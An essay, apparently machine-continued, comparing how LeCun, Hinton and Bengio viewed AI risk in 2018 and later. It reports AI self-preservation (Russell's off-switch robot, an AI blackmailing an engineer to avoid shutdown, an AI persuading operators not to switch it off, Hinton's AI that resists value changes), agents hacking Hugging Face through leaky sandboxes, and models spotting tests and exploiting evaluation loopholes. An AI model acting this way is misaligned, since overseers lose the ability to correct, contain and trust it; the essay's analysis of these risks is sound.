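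His last argument was that a specialized machine could defeat a general one. He pointed out that viruses are extremely stupid but can kill people because they are specialized for it. He said that if people could build an AGI, they could probably also build a narrower AI to destroy it, which would be more efficient at that job. He concluded that "every issue has its own solution built in".

Specialized systems often do beat general ones. A dedicated chess program, for example, still beats a general-purpose language model at chess. But smallpox was specialized too, and people eradicated it because their general intelligence let them work out how it spread and how to stop it. Someone would also have to build the defending machine in advance, notice the threat in time and keep the defending machine under control.

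### The 2019 debate about a coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in an article for Scientific American that nobody should fear the Terminator. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where Russell and Bengio joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that machines with almost any goal will share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

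Russell turned his coffee-fetching machine into a small decision problem. The robot is rewarded only for bringing coffee. A human might switch it off first, but the robot can press a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p, the robot's average reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button however small p is. In the version on the French site Parlons Futur, Russell calls this "a simple mathematical observation".

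Bengio asked LeCun to respond. LeCun's strongest point was that Russell's robot has a single goal and no safeguards, and that only a very foolish designer would build a powerful machine that way. He said designers would include terms in the objective to discourage harmful behavior, and would keep the ability to add more if something unforeseen went wrong. He also noted that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

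A safeguard term solves the problem as Russell stated it. Suppose the task is worth 1 point, the robot loses 10 points for disabling a person, and the chance of being switched off is 5 percent. Pressing the button gains the robot only 0.05 points, so it leaves the person alone. But if the task is worth 1,000 points, pressing the button gains it 50, which is more than the penalty. The penalty also covers only what the designers thought of, so the robot might still lock the kitchen door to stop people from reaching its off switch.

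Russell therefore showed that a machine could resist being switched off without any special drive to do so, and LeCun showed that such resistance isn't inevitable. Neither showed how common it would be in the systems people build. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar complaint on his site TurnTrout. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but he thinks everyone involved should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best strategy, or that training teaches it to seek power.

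### Friction and the fast takeoff

LeCun told Ford that he "absolutely" did not believe in a fast takeoff. He accepted that more intelligent machines would increasingly help to design their successors, and that this would speed up progress. But he rejected the idea that machines would jump from the intelligence of a rat to that of an orangutan, then reach human level a week later and far exceed it within another month. He said people who predict this ignore the "friction terms" in the equation that governs technological progress. Every physical process, he argued, eventually runs short of something.

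A simple equation shows what friction does. Let x be the capability of AI and r its growth rate. Without friction, capability grows exponentially:

dx/dt = r·x.

With a ceiling K, it grows more slowly as it gets closer to K:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K).

The table starts at x = 1 and sets r so that capability without friction doubles every year.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10 |
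|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 10.0 |

For the first five years, growth with a ceiling of 1,000 looks almost the same as growth without one. LeCun is right that growth has to level off, but this is reassuring only if it does so before machines are much more capable than people. Nobody knows of a reason the limit should be near the abilities of a human brain, which has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts.

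Friction could also slow progress long before it reaches any ceiling, which is closer to LeCun's point. People who expect a fast takeoff think r itself will rise as AI takes over the research. Researchers now have some data on whether that rise outweighs the friction.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The first careful measurements supported LeCun. In a trial with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 19 percent longer when people could use AI. In a follow-up with some of the same programmers, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*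 concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Although more code isn't the same as more research, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

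The November estimate that moved the AI Futures Project's dates came from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they mainly used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

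Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, and real research is messier. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That is a serious gap, particularly for the claim that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

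The best account of the friction comes from someone who is worried about a fast takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling in the pace of progress to how much faster the researchers must be working:

- Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
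- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of work, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done.
- The easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, which pushes the figure up to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure, although METR has found such self-reports unreliable. On these numbers, LeCun was right that friction is strong, because a tenfold increase in researchers' speed only doubles the pace of progress. But he was wrong to say that people who expect a fast takeoff ignore friction, since Cotra includes it and finds that simply extrapolating the trend still leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

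Google DeepMind has reported nothing comparable. *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and said humans were still involved in the parts that AI was automating. Those two findings are compatible because, by Cotra's calculation, a modest gain in researchers' output barely changes the overall pace.

The evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic by a substantial but uncertain amount, and perhaps by less elsewhere. LeCun predicted this kind of acceleration. He ruled out a leap within weeks, and nobody has observed one, but his reason for ruling it out looks weaker than it did in 2018.

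### Why text came first

LeCun's forecast about self-supervised learning was one of the best in Ford's book. He named the kind of learning that would matter most, and language models based on it were in wide use within five years, about half the time he had allowed. But he didn't expect it to succeed first with text. He told Ford that language was a by-product of intelligence and gave the example of orangutans, which have no language but understand the world well enough to make tools.

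At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said language models succeed because "language is easy", as Fortune (2026) reported. He meant easy compared with the physical world. A language model chooses the next piece of text from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 possibilities and can give each one a probability. No such list exists for the next second of a video. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A network trained to predict every pixel with the smallest squared error does best by drawing a faint ball in both places, which matches neither outcome.

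LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It doesn't try to predict the pixels. One network, the encoder, turns what the system sees now (x) into a short list of numbers that describes the scene. It does the same for what the system sees later (y). A second network, the predictor, tries to get from the first description to the second, given the action (a) that the system takes in between. Training reduces the error

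‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖².

The encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, and keep the position of the car in front. It could also reduce the error to zero by describing every scene with the same numbers, but those descriptions would be useless, so the training has to penalize that. Once the predictor works, the system can try out actions in its model before it takes any, like the driver who can foresee the fall from the cliff.

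This design also helps explain why LeCun worries little about losing control of AI. The system would choose the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and its designers could add costs for hurting people, so the safeguards he described in 2019 would apply to every decision. But they would work only if the model predicted the harm and the designers had defined it properly. Russell's coffee robot example raises much the same problem.

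LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding, and that research by people close to LeCun has given JEPA theoretical support but also shown that current models are still brittle. In a talk at the VivaTech conference in Paris, LeCun called language models useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*).

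The state of robotics is still the best evidence for his view. At Davos he pointed out that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. Whether AI needs a world model to become dangerous is a separate question. According to Park (2026), in the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, LeCun said in Seoul on October 12, 2026, that current AI merely replays human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. Those two exceptions cover much of what AI researchers do. If language models can speed up that work, they might help people build the better architecture LeCun wants, perhaps much sooner than he expects.

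### His latest statements on dates and danger

LeCun has shortened his forecast, even though he still thinks most of the industry is working on the wrong method. He mentioned 50 or 100 years to Ford, but in October 2024 he wrote on X that reaching human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade.

LeCun's view of the danger has barely changed. In 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). By May 2026 he was also arguing that the warnings do harm. He told Axios that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). That is a good reason to warn people carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

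In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

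He may well be right about the cause, but his explanation is hard to reconcile with two of his older arguments. Bostrom and Russell warn about machines that do harm while doing what someone asked, with no desire for power. In 2019, LeCun's main reassurance was that competent designers would build in safeguards. If one of the world's leading AI companies can't build a secure sandbox, safeguards are harder to get right in practice than he told Ford, even if the engineering is simple in principle.

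In 2018 LeCun saw no need to regulate AI research, only applications such as cars and medicines. He worried more about job disruption and about a few companies holding too much power. In Seoul he opposed calls to slow down and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. Aviation shows that strict standards can make a dangerous technology safe. But engineers developed many of those standards by investigating crashes, and people might not survive a loss of control over AI to learn from it in the same way.

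## Geoffrey Hinton: from a distant prospect to a public warning

In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton told Ford that people should worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses, "not ultra-intelligent systems". He was then a vice president at Google and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. In May 2023 he left Google and warned that AI might take control away from people. By the autumn of 2026 he thought there were perhaps one or two years left to prepare. Bengio also became more worried, but LeCun did not. Hinton says he changed his mind because of how digital networks share what they learn, which he had already discussed with Ford without alarm.

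### What Hinton told Ford

In Packt Publishing's transcript, Hinton accepted Ford's definition of AGI but thought most people were wrong about how it would arrive. He expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things while staying much worse at others. They would interpret medical images very well, for example, but reason about them badly. He also expected "communities" of systems rather than a single general-purpose machine like Star Trek's Commander Data, because a community can take in far more data than one system can.

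He thought reasoning would come late and that big networks would need "quite a long time" to match people at it. He believed it had also evolved late in humans, on top of older abilities such as perception and movement. But he didn't want to speed up progress by attaching a logic program to a neural network. He compared that to a car maker who concedes that electric motors work well and then uses one to inject petrol into the engine.

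Ford asked Hinton when a machine would pass a two-hour Turing test, which Ford used in place of AGI. Hinton saw a reasonable probability of this happening "somewhere between 10 and 100 years" later, or between 2028 and 2118, a range so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong. He gave only a "very small probability" of it happening before the end of the next decade, presumably 2029. That estimate now looks too low, since language models already fool most judges in short conversations.

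Hinton also saw a high probability that something else would wipe out humanity within the 100 years. He named two existential threats "much bigger than AI": nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student making a virus that is very contagious, very lethal and slow to show symptoms. He didn't explain the ranking, but it fits his timetable, because nuclear weapons already existed and human-level AI might be a century away. In a later interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he connected AI to the virus threat, saying that both the United States and China want to prevent AI from making new viruses easier to create.

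On most other risks, he blamed society rather than the technology. If AI made workers more productive, he said, the result would depend on whether the gains were shared or went to the richest 1 percent. He supported a basic income and said he had moved to Canada because its taxes were higher. He still blames society. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying of rich people using AI to replace workers, "That's not AI's fault. That is the capitalist system."

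### What he noticed about language models

Hinton understood the basic method behind language models long before they became famous. He told Ford about a small network from the mid-1980s that learned facts about a family tree. Given "Charlotte" and "mother", it had to produce "Victoria". It learned a list of features for each person, and these features interacted to produce the answer without anyone giving it rules about families. He also described how a network can learn by predicting the next word, which is self-supervised learning, though he didn't use that name.

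He thinks today's models work in much the same way, so he rejects the complaint that they are only glorified autocomplete. Old autocomplete programs, he told Zhao, kept a table of common phrases, so "fish and" led to "chips". He argues that a model that has to predict the first word of someone's answer can't do it well without understanding the question. This is a good reply to people who think the models look up phrases, but it doesn't establish how deeply the models understand.

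He was surprised by how much the method achieved. In an interview with Scott Pelley of CBS, which Digital Scholarship quotes, he said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knew far more than Pelley did. He took this to suggest that the chatbot had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". The comparison doesn't quite show that, because chatbots train on vastly more text than anyone could read, and so could know more than a person while learning less from each sentence.

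Hinton had long assumed that AI would get smarter by becoming more like the brain. In 2018 he was working on a project called Capsules, inspired by columns of cells in the brain. He recalls in a podcast passage, reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, that he "suddenly realized" digital AI had something much better than what brains have.

Hinton went public with his fears about AI at the start of May 2023. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and that it was now very close to doing so. He had previously thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*.

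Hinton told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving Google anyway, although many headlines said he had quit to speak out. But he said he timed his departure so that he could talk freely to the New York Times on May 1. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he couldn't discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business while the company was paying him.

Hinton probably didn't hold much back from Ford, since the 30 to 50 years he later said he had believed in is well within the range he gave in 2018. He also told Lazarus, a journalist at The Spectator, in 2023 that the risks had seemed "a long way off" until very recently.

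### How identical networks pool what they learn

The advantage that struck Hinton depends on copying. A developer can put the same network, with the same weights, on many computers. Each copy reads different data and calculates how it should change each of its weights. The copies then average those changes and all apply the result. If there are n copies and copy i wants to change a certain weight by Δᵢ, the new weight in every copy is

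w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n.

The copies are still identical afterwards, so they can repeat the process. Each copy benefits from all the data even though it processed only a fraction.

This works because a given connection does the same job in every copy, but brains are all wired differently. Hinton told Ford, "there's no way that you can give me your connection strengths", and added that they would be no use to him anyway. People have to teach by example instead. He cited Donald Trump's tweets, which he thought did more to show followers how to react to a situation than to convey facts.

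In a lecture summarized by Stellar Moments, Hinton calls what the brain does "mortal computation". A brain's connection strengths suit only its own neurons, so its knowledge dies with it. But brains use little energy and can be grown cheaply, whereas digital chips have to be manufactured very precisely. He has described digital networks as immortal, MIT Sloan reports, because their weights can outlast any one computer.

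In the same lecture, he estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that two digital systems can share a billion bits, ten million times as much. A large model can exchange far more, since sending a trillion weights stored as 16-bit numbers takes 16 trillion bits.

| What is passed on | Bits | Equivalent in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 100 | 1 |
| Hinton's lecture example | 1 billion | 10 million |
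| A trillion weights at 16 bits each | 16 trillion | 160 billion |

Someone who heard a sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 25,000 years to hear 160 billion of them.

But these figures measure the size of the message, not how much anyone learns from it. Suppose a copy has just read a million pieces of text, each chosen from a list of 100,000 possibilities. Each piece carries at most about 17 bits (2¹⁷ is roughly 131,000), so the whole text carries at most about 17 million. The copy can't have learned more than that from the text, but sending its changes takes 16 trillion bits, so by this measure nearly all of the message is redundant.

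The main advantage is that the copies can divide up the reading. Ten thousand copies can each read a different ten-thousandth of a library, and each ends up with roughly what one copy would have learned by reading all of it. People can't do this, because each would still have to study what the others had read. Hinton gave The Spectator the example of a doctor who had seen 100 million patients. A human doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years sees 200,000, so Hinton's doctor would have the experience of 500 careers.

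He also told the magazine that when one agent learns something, all the others know it instantly. That is true only if someone combines the changes from each copy, as developers do during training. A chatbot doesn't automatically share what one customer tells it with every other copy.

Hinton already had most of this argument in 2018. He told Ford that people can't exchange connection strengths, which he used to explain why the brain isn't a database of facts. Separately, he said that AGI wouldn't be a single robot because advanced AI would need communities of systems, with the data divided among them. When Ford asked whether he meant something that would emerge from the internet, Hinton answered, "No, it's the same with people." He said that people learn mostly from training experiences that others pass on, and he expected AI to do the same. He later realized that AI systems don't have to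 learn from one another in that slow, human way.

### From more knowledge to a takeover

Sharing weights explains how AI might come to know more than people. To explain why AI would take control, Hinton uses an argument very close to Russell's coffee robot. He told Zhao that an agent needs to be able to set subgoals, just as someone who wants to go to America first has to get to an airport, and that one of those subgoals will be to stay in existence. He had made the same point in a July 2025 speech in Shanghai, which Jin and Qian (2025) reported in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*.

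His evidence includes an experiment in which an AI read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The AI threatened to reveal the affair. The setup was artificial, because the experimenters supplied both the threat and the secret. But nobody told the AI to blackmail anyone, so the experiment is evidence against LeCun's claim that machines won't try to protect themselves unless someone builds in that drive.

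Hinton partly agrees with critics who say that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately clever one might decide to get rid of people, while a really clever one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live better. But like Bostrom, he doesn't think understanding is enough. He says that more intelligence makes people safer only if their well-being is the AI's main concern, and that at present it isn't.

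Hinton told Zhao that switching off a dangerous system, which others propose as a safeguard, won't work if the system is much better at persuasion than people are. It could talk the person in charge of the switch out of using it, for instance by warning that the electricity would fail and the world would starve. His example of the power of talk was the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which Trump encouraged without going there himself. Persuading a trained operator who expects to be manipulated would be harder than moving a crowd of supporters, though a superintelligence might well manage it.

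LeCun's main technical objection is that language models don't understand the physical world. Hinton told Zhao that he partly agrees. He said a model can learn about the world from symbols alone, since one that has seen only lists of moves in a board game will in effect build its own model of the board. But he considers this very inefficient, and would add vision and preferably a robot arm. He and LeCun therefore want to build fairly similar systems, and their disagreement about danger doesn't come from this technical question.

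### His probability of catastrophe

In July 2025, Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. He added that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports his estimate as a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. In a November 2026 interview for Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he gave no number but spoke of "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate people. These statements don't show a trend, because they cover different periods and a catastrophe needn't kill everyone.

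In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called the 10 to 20 percent figure "not grounded on science" and said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered that he was pointing out a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

Huang is right that no data or model produced the figure. Hinton's own account of forecasting also implies that a probability covering 20 years is little more than a guess. He compares predicting AI to driving in fog, where each 100 yards might block 99 percent of the light. A driver can see the car in front at 100 yards, where 1 percent of the light gets through, but not at 200, where 0.01 percent does. Hinton thinks people can see AI's next year or two fairly clearly, but that five years is too far.

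But his case for caution doesn't depend on a precise number, because even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. The forecasting mistakes he admits to in his interview with Zhao came from expecting too little of AI. Around 2015, he would have said that systems able to answer almost any question like a mediocre expert were 30 years away, but they arrived in less than ten.

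The bus comparison has a different weakness. People lose almost nothing by skipping a bus ride, but giving up AI would mean losing medical treatments that might save many lives. Bostrom's argument about surgery is largely about that loss. Hinton doesn't want to give up AI either, because he values its uses in medicine and education, so the comparison supports a stricter policy than the one he recommends.

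Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, said in 2025 that organizations and people who benefit from fear of AI were exaggerating it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Sutton didn't name Hinton, and the charge would fit Hinton poorly, since he waited until he had left Google to give his warning, while Huang sells the chips that AI companies need. Hinton is also less certain of disaster than his reputation suggests. He told Zhao that people who are very confident of a good outcome and people who are very confident of a bad one are both "crazy".

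### A mother instead of an assistant

In August 2025 Hinton suggested that companies should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that company leaders imagine superintelligence as a brilliant assistant who does all the work while they keep control and take the credit. He considers this arrangement hopeless once the assistant is much smarter than the boss. The only example he knows of a much less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

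Hinton told Zhao that evolution put a great deal of effort into making mothers look after their babies. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she really does care about it. He thinks a machine built to care in this way would keep its values even if it could rewrite its own code. Most mothers, he said, would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off, because they know it would be bad for the baby. This is a hopeful version of Bostrom's argument about stable goals, since a machine that would resist changes to a bad goal would also resist changes to a good one. If one AI mother went wrong, Hinton would rely on other AI mothers to control her.

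The proposal gives up more human control than it first appears to. A baby can make its mother come running, but it can't overrule her, and a good mother often ignores what her baby wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a toddler in a self-driving car as their example of someone who shouldn't have an off switch. Hinton accepts the toddler's position for the whole human race. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports him saying that "you can't fire your mother". This is as much a drawback as an advantage, because people couldn't correct the machine if its developers had got its instincts slightly wrong.

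Hinton's proposal for an AI mother also doesn't avoid the difficulty he sees in alignment. He told Zhao that people disagree so much that asking AI to follow human values is like asking someone to draw a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles. An AI that cared for people as a mother does would still have to decide between billions of them, many at war with one another. At most, it would have to choose whose welfare comes first instead of whose orders to follow.

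The largest gap is that nobody knows how to build such instincts, which Hinton presents as a research problem. He wants institutes in several countries to test methods on their own country's most capable AI and share what works, without revealing how that AI was made. He thinks governments would cooperate, because none of them wants AI to take over. He also recommends that developers choose training data more carefully, which they could do now, though he doesn't expect that to solve the whole problem. He said that he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, and that companies shouldn't train models on them either.

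### One or two years to prepare

By September 2026 Hinton was concentrating on governments. After briefing US senators on September 16, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, as Ma reports. In 2018 he told Ford that he wanted "lots of regulation" but was no expert on it. He says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. He now favors a process modeled on the approval of new drugs, in which a company would have to submit evidence to independent evaluators before releasing a powerful system.

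In an October podcast interview described in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he estimated that one or two years were left to prepare. The estimate assumes that models keep improving quickly and that AI starts to help develop its successors. He also described discussing a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with OpenAI's GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and returned the results in minutes. He estimated that this would once have taken a week. He still relied on his own experience to choose the question and interpret the answer. Even so, designing an experiment takes a fair amount of the reasoning that he had expected AI to develop late.

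His views on slowing down have also changed. In 2023 he told Lazarus that there was no chance "whatsoever" of a pause, because China would carry on if the West stopped. He still says that AI development won't stop, but in November 2026 he told Kennedy that he wanted to slow it down and wasn't convinced that a careful company such as Anthropic should press ahead in case China gets there first. The month before, he had joined several hundred scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards.

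He hasn't withdrawn the maternal proposal, though he told Kennedy simply that people weren't working nearly hard enough on how to "share the planet" with a superintelligence. He has become less comfortable with his part in creating AI. In 2023 he called his decision to work on it wise at the time, and in 2025 he told Zhao that his absence would have delayed it by only a week or two. More recently, TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* quoted him as saying it might have been better never to have developed it.

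## Yoshua Bengio: from "science fiction" to full-time work on the danger

In 2018 Yoshua Bengio told Ford that AI escaping human control was "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He was then scientific director of Mila, the AI institute he had created in Montreal, and the only one of the three pioneers of deep learning who didn't work for a technology company. He now runs a nonprofit that is trying to prevent such a loss of control, and in September 2026 he warned the UN Security Council about it. He says he had looked away from the danger because facing it meant questioning his life's work, and much of what he told Ford fits that explanation.

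### What Bengio told Ford

In Packt Publishing's transcript, Bengio refused to give a date for AGI. "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," he said, although he was sure it wouldn't happen in the next few years. He expected neural networks to remain the basis of AI but thought they lacked important abilities, such as understanding cause and effect and reasoning step by step. He also doubted that a computer could learn what words mean just by reading lots of text, without linking the words to images or objects.

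Ford asked Bengio about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Bengio wasn't concerned, though he thought it fine that some people studied the question. He said such scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now". He said things might be different in a few decades, adding, "I have no idea".

These answers don't fit together very well. Bengio's dismissal of the dangers depended on AGI being far off, but he had just said that he had no clue when it would arrive, and he had ruled out only the next few years.

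He feared that talk of superintelligence distracted people from problems they could act on immediately. One was autonomous weapons. He had signed a letter to KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be moving into research on them, and KAIST had promised to avoid military systems without a human in the loop. Another was political manipulation, which the scandal over Facebook and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had just put in the news. He also mentioned biased data that reinforces discrimination.

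Bengio thought it "crazy" to let machines make moral decisions, such as whether a prisoner should go free, because they had no moral understanding. Ford objected that human judgment is often poor, and that a security robot could hold its fire until it had been shot. Bengio still preferred an imperfect human judge to a machine that "doesn't understand what it's doing".

Bengio already strongly favored regulation. He didn't trust companies to police themselves, because they mainly want to maximize profits and aren't fully open about what they do. He wanted governments to act together, since many of the problems cross borders. Bostrom, who was far more worried about superintelligence, thought it was too early to involve governments in that problem.

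### What changed his mind

In August 2023, Bengio described how he had changed his mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had reviewed a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument about misaligned machines, but it didn't change his belief that AI research was on a good course. (That same year, he asked LeCun to answer Russell in their debate about the coffee robot.) He still thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and his lab's systems were too incompetent to seem threatening.

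When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it handled language and how often it at least appeared to reason. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at reasoning. He was struck that OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental and had mostly used more computing power and more or better data. He had spent over two years on his own method for closing the remaining gap in reasoning, so he could imagine someone closing it soon.

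He shortened his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, "with 90% confidence", or roughly 2028 to 2043. If he thought it was as likely to arrive before that range as after it, he gave it only a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland and colleagues now think it is quite likely to arrive that early.

Hinton's argument about how fast digital networks share knowledge also influenced Bengio. Bengio noted that human speech carries only about 39 bits a second, and concluded that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman. He also realized that people could cheaply turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet, as the program AutoGPT had shown. When he read more about AI safety, he found that nobody knew how to control such an agent.

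That spring he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. In a May 2023 blog post, he defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. Like Bostrom's paperclip argument, this definition doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malicious.

### Why he says he looked away

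Bengio changed his forecast because of the evidence, but he thinks he had taken the danger so lightly for psychological reasons. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that people want to see their work as good for society, so they brush aside the thought that it might be destructive or look for reassuring arguments. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that recognizing the danger was like learning that you had been "building a bomb". His grandson, then 20 months old, made the danger harder to ignore.

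He has since become harsher on himself. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, an essay for the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time.

We can't tell his motives from the interview, but his answers match what he says he believed. He told Ford that others could study the question and that the danger, if any, was decades away. His optimism was also selective. He spoke frankly about weapons, advertising and surveillance, which were problems with how people used AI. Loss of control, the one risk he dismissed, was different because it made the research itself potentially dangerous. When Ford asked about competition from China, Bengio said that more researchers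 were good for the science, and objected only to what the Chinese government might do with the results.

He also had reason to doubt his sense of how far off advances were. He told Ford that a system that wrote captions for images amazed him in 2014, and that a year earlier he would have said it couldn't be done so soon. He said translation and AlphaGo had surprised him too. But he used these examples to show how exciting the field was, and didn't ask whether AGI might also arrive sooner than he expected.

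Bengio's two main premises in 2018 were that human-level AI was distant and that dangerous AI would be unlike existing systems. He later gave up both but kept his distrust of companies and his belief in international rules, which is probably why he began campaigning so soon after changing his mind.

Bengio's favorite line of research also changed. In 2018 he called training agents in virtual worlds "the new frontier". There, agents could learn about cause and effect by acting and seeing the results. He now regards learning to act for rewards as a main source of the danger.

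He admits that he may still be biased, and his 2023 essay asks people on both sides to be humble. Without mentioning the Ford interview, he wrote that ridiculing others' views as science fiction is incompatible with an open mind, and that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too. He also quoted Szilard's recollection of a disagreement with the physicist Enrico Fermi about a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks scientists should be as cautious as Fermi in their claims, but that decision-makers should act more like Szilard.

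### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, with Hinton and Russell among the senior advisers. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated people to an advisory panel. The report summarizes research and makes no policy recommendations. It doesn't necessarily represent Bengio's own views, so it is better evidence of what a broad group can accept than of what he believes.

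Its conclusion about loss of control, in which AI operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it, is more moderate than his speeches. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it concluded that evidence of the relevant abilities is growing, but that current systems aren't capable enough to cause a loss of control. There is already evidence that AI systems use their limited abilities to undermine control in some situations.

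Bengio and colleagues also warn that testing has become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This weakens the reassuring half of the conclusion, that current systems aren't capable enough, because it depends partly on such tests.

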